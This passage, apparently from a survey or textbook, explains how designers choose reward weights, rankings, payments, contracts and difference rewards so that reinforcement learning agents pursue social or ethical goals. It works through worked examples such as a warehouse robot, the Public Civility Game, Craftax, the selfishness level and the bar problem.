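Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues saw this in a version where the agents take turns. The first agent could carry extra wood to the factory for the next one, at a penalty of 12 points. With a small weight, it made only concessions that lost it few points, such as returning the key. With a large weight, it carried the extra wood, even though the next agent could have fetched it for the same penalty or a smaller one. The total reward was highest at a weight in between.

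The upper limit of 1 depends on both agents' rewards being on the same scale. If the second agent's points were ten times as large for the same events, the changes would come at 1/900 and 0.1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that weights that correct for such differences may be difficult to find.

In the warehouse, suppose there is a fourth action, D, in which the robot abandons its shelves for the whole day. It has an own reward of 0 and a goal probability of 0.95. D overtakes C at a weight of 5 / 0.05 = 100. A designer who wants C therefore has a range from 15 to 100 to aim for, and a "safe" weight of 1,000 would leave the shelves empty. (By definition D is now the socially best action, which is one more reason not to pursue goal probability at any price.)

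When several agents choose at once, each agent's best action depends on the others' choices. The corresponding threshold in this case is the selfishness level, which the next section covers.

### From actions to policies

An agent that makes many decisions in a row chooses between policies, and it may have millions of them. The same comparison still works if the designer replaces the rewards and probabilities of single actions with the expected totals of whole policies. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call this ethical embedding. They give each policy three expected totals:

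- V₀ is the own reward.
- V_N is the sum of penalties for breaking norms, which is 0 at best.
- V_E is the sum of rewards for praiseworthy actions, which is 0 at worst.

A policy is ethical if it has the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E. An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy has a higher V₀. The designer must find a weight w such that every policy that maximises V₀ + w · (V_N + V_E) is ethical-optimal.

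Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever there is at least one ethical policy. When an unethical policy is the agent's best, some ethical policy still has a higher social total, so a large enough weight will make that ethical policy better overall. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), so one of the unethical ones requires the largest weight to overcome, and any weight above that makes an ethical policy the agent's best.

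Their algorithm finds a sufficient weight in these steps:

1. Find every policy that is the agent's best for at least one positive weight. This set is part of what mathematicians call the convex hull.
2. Within it, find the policy with the highest V_N + V_E.
3. Compare this policy with each of the others, from every state, and set the weight just above the largest ratio of own value lost to social value gained.

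Finding the set in the first step takes most of the computation. If the set contains n policies, the computation required is roughly n · log n times that of solving the ordinary problem with a single reward.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small gridworld called the Public Civility Game. An agent on its way to a destination finds garbage blocking its path. It loses 1 point per step and gets 20 for arriving. It also loses 10 ethical points if it throws the garbage at another agent, which breaks a norm, and earns 10 if it pushes the garbage into a bin. The bin is some steps away, so discounting reduces the value of those 10 points to 2.4 at the start.

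| Policy | Own value | Norm penalties | Praise | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Obey the norm but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

As in the warehouse, the middle policy sets the threshold, which is (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. Comparing only the first and last rows would give 4.08 / 12.4 ≈ 0.33, and an agent with that weight would obey the norm but ignore the bin. With a weight of 0.71, an agent learned to use the bin through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values by trial and error.

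The guarantee has several conditions. The ethical rewards must be correct. The designer must know the environment well enough to calculate the set of policies, and the agent must find its best policy, which learning algorithms are guaranteed to do in small problems but not in large ones. Finally, an ethical policy must exist, meaning a single policy that does best on both norms and praise.

The last condition always holds for a single social goal, because in a finite problem some policy has the highest probability of reaching it. It can fail when the designer has more than one concern. If a robot could earn 20 points of praise only by breaking a norm that carries a 10-point penalty, no policy could both earn the most praise and avoid the penalty. The weighted sum would then be higher for breaking the norm, and a larger weight would only increase the difference.

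### More values and larger problems

Designers can also rank several values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) treats the agent's own goal as one of these values, called achievement, which does not have to come first. The agent should do as well as possible on the top value, then as well as possible on each later value without doing worse on any value ranked above it. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second.

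Their example has four actions and three values, with the third value ranked first, then the first, then the second.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total with weights 10, 1, 100 | Total with weights 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 |

a₃ ranks highest because it ties with a₂ on the third value and beats it on the first. It also scores highest under both sets of weights. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weights that work, because they assume that providing incentives uses some of the designer's resources.

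Their algorithm handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of values. A later version of this work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to an autonomous vehicle whose values are safety, achievement and comfort. The vehicle learns to behave differently when the designer reorders these values.

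Others have extended the method to several learning agents. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) aims to guarantee that the agents jointly learn ethical behaviour. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, replace the exact calculation with an approximate one. A companion paper, *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, uses deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks. If an approximate search misses a rival like B, the calculated weight will be too low, and the agent will stop at the half-measure.

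### Weighted sums and strict priority

In *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that a weighted sum of rewards is too limited for this purpose. One criticism of weighted sums is that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the relative scale of the rewards, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set out to answer. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues proposed using methods that keep the objectives separate for pluralistic alignment, which means serving people whose values differ.

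Ethical embedding addresses the complaint about scale by calculating the weight from the existing rewards. If the designer of the Public Civility Game had used 1 ethical point for each event instead of 10, the threshold would have been 7 instead of 0.7, and the agent would have behaved the same way.

A weighted sum also can't select every policy. Suppose B, helping a little, earned the warehouse robot 6 points instead of 8. B would then need a weight above 4 / 0.30 ≈ 13.3 to beat A, but C beats A at any weight above 10 and beats B at any weight above 5. As the weight rose past 10, the robot would switch directly from A to C. No weight would make it choose B, even if the designer thought a 70% chance was good enough and wanted to keep the extra point of shelf-stocking.

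A robot that takes A on 40% of occasions and C on the other 60% has an average goal probability of 0.70, the same as B, and an average own reward of 7, which is higher than B's 6. But a customer's chance of getting their order on time is 40% when the robot takes A and 90% when it takes C. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on whether success for one customer makes up for failure for another.

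The main alternative to choosing a weight is to rank the social goal first. Under strict priority, the robot maximises goal probability and uses its own reward only to break ties, so it takes C. However, a 2023 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proves that in any finite problem, some set of positive weights produces the same choice as a strict ranking. The proof applies the threshold formula to two objectives, combines them into one, and repeats the step for each further objective.

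So a designer who wants strict priority can get it from a weighted sum, at least in a finite problem. But strict priority also has the defects of a very large weight. If helping fully raised the goal probability from 0.700 to 0.701, the threshold would be 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and a robot with strict priority would still give up the 3 points. If the probabilities were estimated, the robot would often give up the points because of noise in the estimates.

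The equivalence can fail when the robot chooses from a continuous range. Suppose it can put any effort x between 0 and 1 into helping, with an own reward of 10 − 5x and a goal probability of 0.4 + x − 0.5x². Full effort gives the highest goal probability, 0.9, but the last bit of effort adds almost nothing. For weights above 5, the robot chooses x = 1 − 5/w, which is 0.75 at a weight of 20 and 0.95 at a weight of 100, but never reaches 1. The difference hardly matters in practice, since the goal probability is already 0.899 at a weight of 100.

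A ranking with a threshold is more useful, such as "make the goal probability at least 0.65, then maximise own reward." This selects B whether helping a little earns 8 points or 6, which a weighted sum can't do. The 2023 theorem doesn't cover this kind of ranking.

The difficulty is in training. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which breaks the value of a state into the next reward and the value of the state that follows. Weighted sums preserve this equation. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't apply to the few earlier methods for lexicographic tasks, which have strictly ranked objectives. They describe those methods as heuristics without guarantees that sometimes couldn't reach the goal. Theory for strict rankings is beginning to develop. In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement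 Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) study them in problems where rewards and transitions have a simple linear form.

The forum post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes a small test of the two approaches on one toy problem, BreakableBottles. An agent with a cautious but flexible trade-off found a solution faster than one that had to reach a set level of alignment before it could pursue performance.

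Another option is to set priorities outside the reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a bridge with people on it. If someone falls into the water, a rule gives the robot a duty to rescue them, and it sets its delivery aside. A separate filter blocks actions that would push anyone off the bridge. When duties conflict, the robot follows a priority order that it learns from a human judge's corrections. This approach doesn't require choosing a reward weight, but someone has to recognise which facts matter and supply the judgments.

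### Limits that apply to every episode

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) report an experiment on whether a success in one case makes up for a failure in another. They trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food and points, and growing plants is a slower alternative. An agent with no ethical reward scored 37.1 on average and killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes.

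A weighted sum reduces the agent's total reward by a fixed amount for each killing. An agent that kills one animal in every episode therefore loses the same amount of reward, on average, as an agent that kills two in half of its episodes and none in the rest. No weight can make an agent prefer the first pattern to the second.

Singh and colleagues also trained agents with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training. The designer sets a limit on the average number of killings. After each update, training raises the weight if the agent exceeded the limit and lowers it if the agent stayed below, so the designer doesn't have to calculate a threshold. In the warehouse, a designer could require an average goal probability of 0.80. The weight would then settle around 15, where the robot is indifferent between B and C and can take each half the time. But the limit still applies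 only to the average.

The last method scores each episode as a whole:

score = gate · (game points) − charge · (killings)

The gate is close to 1 if the number of killings is within the limit and close to 0 if it isn't. With a limit of one killing and a charge of 1 per killing, an episode with 35 game points and one killing scores about 34. A second killing lowers the score to about −2. During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in this score. Its observations include its running totals, which show how close it is to the limit.

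All of the methods achieved about the same trade-off between average game points and average killings. The table compares agents with similar game points.

| Method | Game points | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Self-adjusting weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

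The first row exaggerates the problem with weighted sums. That agent had a weight of 0.1 on a penalty of 10, so each killing took 1 point off its reward. Singh and colleagues estimate that a killing was worth about 2.5 points in the game, which puts the weight well below the threshold of 0.25. As expected, the agent killed almost twice as often on average as the other two. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, where the average number of killings was about the same. The gap there is small, though consistent with the theory.

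In a second task, where the agent may harvest only a limited amount of wood, the gap was larger. The agent with a limit per episode exceeded the wood limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, and the agent with the self-adjusting weight did so in 55%. However, each method had only three training runs, and one run collapsed.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the running totals explained the result by also showing them to an agent whose reward was a weighted sum. That agent's worst episodes barely improved, so the difference seems to come from the reward. For harms that offset each other, such as electricity use, they recommend the simpler methods based on averages. Late parcels may also offset each other, if an early delivery one day really makes up for a missed truck the day before, but injuries don't.

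### A weight taken from human guilt

In all of these methods, the designer decides how much the social goal matters. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure this in people instead. They used data from an earlier study in which 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with equal chances of a high and a low payment. Sometimes a participant chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds.

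Mehta and Shah estimated how much each kind of outcome changed people's happiness. They defined guilt as the extra drop when the partner got a bad result from the participant's choice, compared with a bad result from the partner's own choice. The estimate was 1.118. (The participants were in a brain scanner, but this number comes only from the happiness ratings.)

Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents to play a similar game in which they took turns choosing for both. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payment, the agent lost the shortfall multiplied by the weight. They measured how often the agents chose the safe payment at each of four weights.

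| Weight | Where it came from | Safe choices | Combined return of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guilt | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | Arbitrary constant | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | Full shortfall | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | Human data | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| – | Human participants | 48.4% | – |

The agents whose weight was estimated from human data came closest to the human rate. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can replace some of the guesswork in setting a social reward, but the estimate of 1.118 is too uncertain to give this much support. Its standard error is 7.39, its p-value is 0.44, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all or with a weight many times larger than any they tested. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate isn't statistically significant and treat it as a starting guess.

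The units don't match either, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome, but the agents multiply it by a shortfall in payments. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11, and the agents would presumably have behaved much like agents without guilt.

Safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, and 1.118 was the largest weight compared, so a slightly larger one might have matched people better. Each weight had only one training run, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% is due to chance.

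In a typical lottery in the game, the low payment is 15 below the average and the partner gets it half the time, so the expected shortfall is 7.5. By the threshold formula, an agent with a weight of 1.118 takes such a lottery only if its average payment beats the safe one by more than 1.118 × 7.5 ≈ 8.4 points. It turns down any lottery with a smaller advantage, even though that lottery would be better on average for both players. People may behave this way, but a designer who wants the best expected result for the partner would need to reward the partner's gains as well as penalise the losses.

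## Designing the reward when several agents choose

In the warehouse example so far, only one robot chooses. When several agents choose at once, the social reward has to make the desired combination of actions a Nash equilibrium. If the agents learn by trial and error, each must also be able to tell from its reward what difference its own action made.

### The selfishness level

Bill and Rose get 2 each if both give their caps away, but either could get 3 by keeping a cap while the other gives. A designer could add α times their total payoff to each agent's reward. The total is 4 if both give and 3 if only one does. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 + 4α by giving and 3 + 3α by keeping, so giving is at least as good once α reaches 1.

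Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, generalise this. They change each player's payoff to

r_i(s) = p_i(s) + α · SW(s)

where s is a combination of actions, p_i is player i's own payoff and SW is social welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. For Bill and Rose it is 1.

For a social optimum s to be an equilibrium, no player may gain by switching alone to some other combination s′. That requires

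α ≥ (p_i(s′) − p_i(s)) / (SW(s) − SW(s′))

Apt and Schäfer call the right-hand side the appeal factor of the switch. It is the player's private gain divided by the loss in total welfare. The formula has the same form as the single-agent threshold weight, with welfare in place of goal probability.

Their theorem turns appeal factors into the selfishness level:

1. List the social optima from which no player would gain by switching alone to another social optimum. Apt and Schäfer call these stable.
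2. For each one, find the largest appeal factor among all the switches that would benefit the player making them.
3. The selfishness level is the smallest of these numbers.

The stability condition is needed because switching between two social optima doesn't change the group's welfare. If the player gains from the switch, no multiple of welfare added to its reward can outweigh that gain.

Any α above the selfishness level also works. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the level unchanged. Multiplying only one player's payoffs can change it, so the designer has to put the agents' rewards on a common scale.

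An equilibrium with very low welfare can be easy to fix. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0.01, a lone defector gets 1.01 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two selfish players both defect and lose 99% of the available welfare. But a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains only 0.01 and lowers the pair's total payoff by 0.99, so the selfishness level is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01.

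### More agents can make cooperation easier or harder

In the Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, cooperating costs a player c and gives each of the others b. A player who stops cooperating saves c, while the others lose b(n − 1) between them, so the group loses b(n − 1) − c. The selfishness level is therefore

c / (b(n − 1) − c)

With b = 2 and c = 1, the two-player game is Bill and Rose's game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Its level is 1 / (2 − 1) = 1, and with five players the level is 1 / (8 − 1) = 1/7.

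The token-sharing experiment described earlier was a public goods game, in which a shared pool grows by a factor of m before the players split it equally. A player who holds back 1 unit keeps that unit but loses a share m/n of what it would have become, for a gain of 1 − m/n. The group loses m − 1. If m is less than n, the selfishness level is

(1 − m/n) / (m − 1)

With m = 2, this is 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten.

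| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma (b = 2, c = 1) | Public goods game (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The columns move in opposite directions because adding players increases the total benefit of cooperation only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, each new player is one more person a cooperator helps without giving up anything more, so defecting does more damage. In the public goods game, a contribution produces the same total benefit however many people share it, so a larger group only reduces the contributor's share. In the token-sharing experiment, with seven agents in one pool and a multiplier of 1.6, the selfishness level is about 1.29.

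### Games with an infinite level

In some games no multiple of welfare makes a social optimum stable. Matching Pennies is the simplest. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. The total is always 0, so adding a multiple of it does nothing, and whoever has just lost always wants to switch. (If the designer lets the players choose at random, tossing the coins is an equilibrium and the level drops to 0.)

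Apt and Schäfer's version of the Tragedy of the Commons has an infinite level for a different reason. Each player takes a fraction of a common resource, and each unit taken is worth 1 − t, where t is the total that everyone takes. Welfare, t(1 − t), is highest at t = 0.5. If two players take 0.25 each and one of them then increases its share to 0.25 + ε, that player gains ε/4 − ε² and the pair loses ε². The appeal factor is 1/(4ε) − 1, which is 24 for ε = 0.01 and 249 for ε = 0.001. It grows without limit as ε shrinks, so under any finite α a player still gains by taking slightly too much.

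Apt and Schäfer take this to mean that no amount of sharing in social welfare will lead the players to a social optimum. The players can't reach the exact optimum, but a designer can bring them very close to it. In the equilibrium where both players take the same amount, each takes (1 + α) / (3 + 4α).

| α | Total taken | Welfare | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.2222 | 0% |
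| 1 | 0.571 | 0.2449 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.2499 | 99.5% |

When agents choose from a continuous range, the reward may therefore still be worth adding even if the level is infinite. The designer should calculate how much welfare a moderate α would recover.

Bertrand competition, in which two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers, also has an infinite selfishness level. If both firms charge the price that maximises their joint profit, either can take the whole market by charging a penny less, and their joint profit hardly falls. Social welfare here counts only the two firms, so the social optimum is a cartel, and customers are better off if it never becomes stable. Before calculating a selfishness level, the designer has to check that social welfare includes everyone who matters.

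A finite level guarantees only that some equilibrium is a social optimum, and worse equilibria may survive. Apt and Schäfer give a game where both players get 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Its level is 0, yet both choosing B is an equilibrium at every α, because neither player can raise either payoff by switching alone.

### Paying agents from outside

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider someone who can promise payments that depend on what all the players do, but can't redesign the game, forbid actions or fine anybody. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The payer tries to make the desired action dominant for each player while paying out as little as possible.

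The lowest possible cost is the sum of the most each player could gain by departing from the target combination while the others stick to it. Bill and Rose could each gain 1 by keeping a cap while the other gives, so the cost is 2. The payer promises each of them 1 for giving if the other also gives, and 1.10 for giving if the other keeps. Giving is then never worse than keeping, and it is better if the other keeps. Both give, and the payer pays each of them 1. Paying each of them the total payoff in real money, on top of their own payoff, would have cost 8.

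If the target is already an equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to deviate, and the payer can secure it at zero cost by promising payments that never come due. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast server, worth 6 to an agent that has it to itself, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value. The payer wants agent 1 on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is then better for agent 1 whether agent 2 chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2), and slow is likewise better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. They choose different servers, so the payer pays nothing.

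The same method solves the Stag Hunt from earlier, where a player who hunts alone gets −1 and a forager gets 1. Promising an extra 2.10 to anyone who hunts alone raises that payoff to 1.10, so hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does. Both players then hunt, and nobody collects the payment. In principle, a designer can therefore fix coordination problems without paying anything, but must pay to resolve real conflicts of interest.

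This depends on the players believing the promise and understanding its implications. Agents that learn by trial and error would sometimes hunt alone while exploring, and the payer would have to pay them. The payer also has to see what everybody did. The cost of a single target outcome is easy to calculate, but Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the problem is NP-hard when the payer would accept any of several outcomes, so no fast method is known for large games.

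*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies this approach to transport operators, partly to avoid computing an equilibrium. Once the payments make an operator's target action dominant, that operator's best choice no longer depends on what the other operator does.

### Contracts that redistribute the payoffs

Players can also change the payoffs themselves, without an outside payer. *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) sets three conditions for such a scheme. The players must choose a morally best outcome under the new payoffs, the scheme must never pay out more than the game produces, and every player must prefer the new game to the old one.

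If "morally best" means the highest total payoff, a contract exists for every game, provided that everybody can predict how the original game would have gone. Davoust and Rovatsos construct it like this:

1. Work out what each player would get without the contract. Bill and Rose would get 1 each.
2. Find the surplus, which is the best possible total minus the total without the contract. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2.
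3. At the best outcome, give each player their old payoff plus an equal part of the surplus, or 1 + 1 = 2.
4. At every other outcome, divide the total in the same proportions. If only one of them gives, the total is 3 and each gets 1.5.

Bill now gets 2 by giving and 1.5 by keeping if Rose gives, and 1.5 against 1 if she keeps. Giving is dominant.

Giving each player a fixed share of the total doesn't always make the best outcome dominant, although Davoust and Rovatsos say it does. In the Stag Hunt, the total is 4 if both players hunt, 0 if only one does and 2 if neither does. With equal shares, each player gets 0 if only one hunts and 1 if both forage, so a player who expects the partner to forage will forage too. The theorem still holds because the contract can include a fine for anyone who departs from the agreed action, which the three conditions allow.

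For any other moral goal, such as helping the worst-off player, there are games where no contract achieves it. Suppose one player chooses between an outcome that gives the two players 10 and 1 and one that gives them 5 each. The second is better for the worst-off player. But without a contract the chooser would get 10 and the other player 1, so neither will sign for less. Since the total never exceeds 11, a contract can only give them 10 and 1 again. If the players would fall short of the highest possible total without a contract, a contract can give the surplus to the worst-off player, though Davoust and Rovatsos prove that the improvement may be tiny compared with what the goal requires. A designer who wants a larger improvement has to impose a loss on someone.

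Willis and colleagues propose a simpler scheme. Before the game, the agents agree once to give each other fixed shares of their future rewards. The largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant is called the self-interest level. Suppose Bill and Rose each keep a share k. If Bill keeps a cap, he gains k. If he gives it to Rose, she earns 2 more, and he receives 2(1 − k) of that. These gains are equal at k = 2/3, which is the self-interest level. A selfishness level of 1 creates the same incentive, since adding the total to Bill's payoff counts his own payoff twice and Rose's once.

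Transfers are more efficient when each agent shares its reward only with the agents that affect it. Willis and colleagues compare two ways to share rewards in a game where a player who defects gets a reward of 1 and a player who cooperates gives a reward of 3 to the next player in a circle.

| Players | Kept when each agent shares equally with all others | Kept when each agent pays only the one that helps it |
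|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |

The best transfers can be found with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the method is practical for large groups only if they have some regular structure. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the equal-sharing version to games with many steps, where agents exchange shares of the reward from a whole episode.

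Unequal transfers can also assign roles. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game where the total reward is highest if exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing makes all three of the best combinations equilibria, but each player still has to guess who will defect. If the players agree beforehand who will defect, suitable unequal transfers make each player's role their dominant strategy, though each then keeps only 3/11 of their own reward.

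Some agents will refuse to sign the contract. In the game of Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way has no reason to sign, because they can get 4 by standing firm but only 3 if both cooperate under the contract.

### Who can install the added reward

Willis and colleagues object to giving agents any added motive. Such motives "may not be rational to adopt" for independent agents that care only about their own reward, and the definition of the selfishness level doesn't specify where the extra reward comes from. Transfers avoid both problems, since they use only the rewards the game already produces and the agents accept them voluntarily.

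The objection is correct for agents that already have their own goals. But a designer who trains the agents doesn't need their consent, and the extra reward is just a number in the training process. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer write in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal".

This reply works only if one designer controls all the agents. If Bill's owner and Rose's owner train their agents separately, each owner does better with a selfish agent whatever the other does, so the owners now face the dilemma instead of the agents. Davoust and Rovatsos make the same point about programming agents to be moral. Separate owners therefore need a contract, a transfer agreement or an outside payer.

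| Method | Who must act | Source of the reward | What Bill and Rose need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of welfare (Apt and Schäfer) | Whoever trains the agents | Training signal | Add their total to each payoff |
| k-implementation (Monderer and Tennenholtz) | Outside payer | Payer's money | Pay each of them 1 |
| Social contract (Davoust and Rovatsos) | All players | The game's payoffs | Split every total equally |
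| Reward transfer (Willis and colleagues) | All players | The game's payoffs | Each passes on a third |

At exactly these amounts, Bill and Rose are indifferent between giving and keeping in every row except the social contract's, so in practice the designer should add a little more.

### Showing each agent its own effect

A reward can make the right combination stable and still be almost impossible to learn from. The simulation of 168 agents mentioned earlier, from *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, shows why. Each week, every agent chooses one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth

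x · e^(−x/6)

to the group, so it is best with six visitors and gets worse as the crowd grows. There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold. The best arrangement is therefore to put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 together on the seventh. This gives up one night to save the others, for a total of about 13.2.

Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for every night, updates it after each visit, and tends to choose the night with the highest estimate. The researchers compared three rewards, with 50 runs of each:

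- The equal share divides the night's value among those who came.
- The group reward gives every agent the total for all seven nights.
- The difference reward gives an agent the group's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had stayed at home.

The paper calls the last reward "Wonderful Life", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

With equal shares, the group did badly, and it did worse as the agents learned. In the best arrangement, some agents share a night with 131 others and get almost nothing. Any one of them could get about 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors, so the arrangement doesn't last. If the agents spread out evenly, 24 to a night, the group's total is only about 3.1.

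The difference reward keeps an agent from leaving the crowded night for one that already has six visitors. A seventh visitor would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent would get about −0.03 for moving, compared with almost exactly 0 for staying.

The group reward also led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long.

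The delay comes from the other 167 agents. With 24 visitors on every night, an agent that moves to a different night changes the group's total by about 0.006. Many others try new nights in the same week, and their moves change the total by far more, so an agent's reward may fall even when it makes a good choice. Subtracting the total without the agent removes most of this noise, because the other agents' choices affect both totals. The paper reports that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 11 times when agents are evenly spread, although its own formula gives about 23. The problem grows with the size of the group. The group reward worked well with few agents and poorly with many, while the difference reward was much less sensitive to the number of agents.

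The subtraction doesn't change what an agent should do, because the subtracted total doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. Any choice that raises the agent's reward also raises the group's result by the same amount.

A designer can use this with the selfishness level too, by adding to each agent's payoff α times the difference the agent made to social welfare, instead of α times social welfare itself. The equilibria stay the same, and each agent gets a clearer signal. If Bill's default is to keep the cap, the added term is α when he gives it and 0 when he keeps it so, as before, he gives it once α is at least 1.

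Difference rewards can also need less information than group rewards. An agent at the bar only has to know how many others came on the same night, since its choice doesn't affect the value of the other six nights.

The hard part is knowing what an agent affects. In the bar experiment, the calculation ignored any influence that one agent's visit had on the others' later choices, and this did no harm. The paper also builds a case where this omission matters. Some agents are "leaders", and each has two followers who must attend on the same night as the leader, regardless of their own preference. If the calculation removes the leader's visit but not the followers' visits, it gives the leader a misleading reward. The designer then has to correct the reward by observing which agents' behaviour changes together. A rough estimate of an agent's effects can still be good enough. In a simulated communication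 network, routers with approximate difference rewards achieved much better total throughput than routers that always knew and used the shortest path.

### Keeping a majority accurate

Sometimes the whole group's verdict is what matters. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than any single agent if the agents decide independently and each is right more than half the time. With 25 such agents, each right two-thirds of the time, the majority is right about 96% of the time.

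Mann (2022), in *Optimising Collective Accuracy among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, shows why simply rewarding each agent for being right backfires if the agents decide one after another and can see earlier choices. A rational agent treats those choices as evidence, and will copy them if its own evidence is weak. If the first few agents happen to be wrong, many of the later ones follow them.

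The effect appears even with three agents. In Mann's model, each agent sees a private signal that alone would make it right two-thirds of the time. Rewarding each agent for being right raises average individual accuracy from about 67% to 71% but lowers the majority's accuracy from about 74% to 73%. An agent that copies others is more likely to be right, but the group loses that agent's own evidence. The majority's accuracy falls further in larger groups.

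Mann derives a reward that restores independent choices. Let q be the chance that an agent is right on its own, and Q = q / (1 − q) the odds. Suppose a agents have already chosen option A and b have chosen option B.

1. If these agents chose independently, their choices make the odds Q^(a−b) to 1 that A is correct.
2. Let a correct choice of A pay f_A and a correct choice of B pay f_B. An agent whose own signal favours neither option expects P(A) · f_A from choosing A and P(B) · f_B from choosing B.
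3. The agent should be indifferent at that point, so that the slightest private evidence decides. This requires f_B / f_A = P(A) / P(B) = Q^(a−b).
4. Setting f_A = Q^(−a) and f_B = Q^(−b) satisfies the condition for every possible history.

Since every agent then follows its own signal, the assumption of independence in the first step holds.

With q = 2/3, Q is 2, so each earlier choice of an option halves the reward for choosing it correctly. If three agents have chosen A and one has chosen B, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. The reward is 1/8 for a correct choice of A and 1/2 for a correct choice of B. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 for A and 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 for B, so copying the majority has no advantage. The total reward can never exceed Q / (Q − 1), which is 2 here, however many agents take part.

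Under this reward the majority is as accurate as the jury theorem predicts, so the group of 25 is again right 96% of the time. Each agent's own accuracy falls back to two-thirds.

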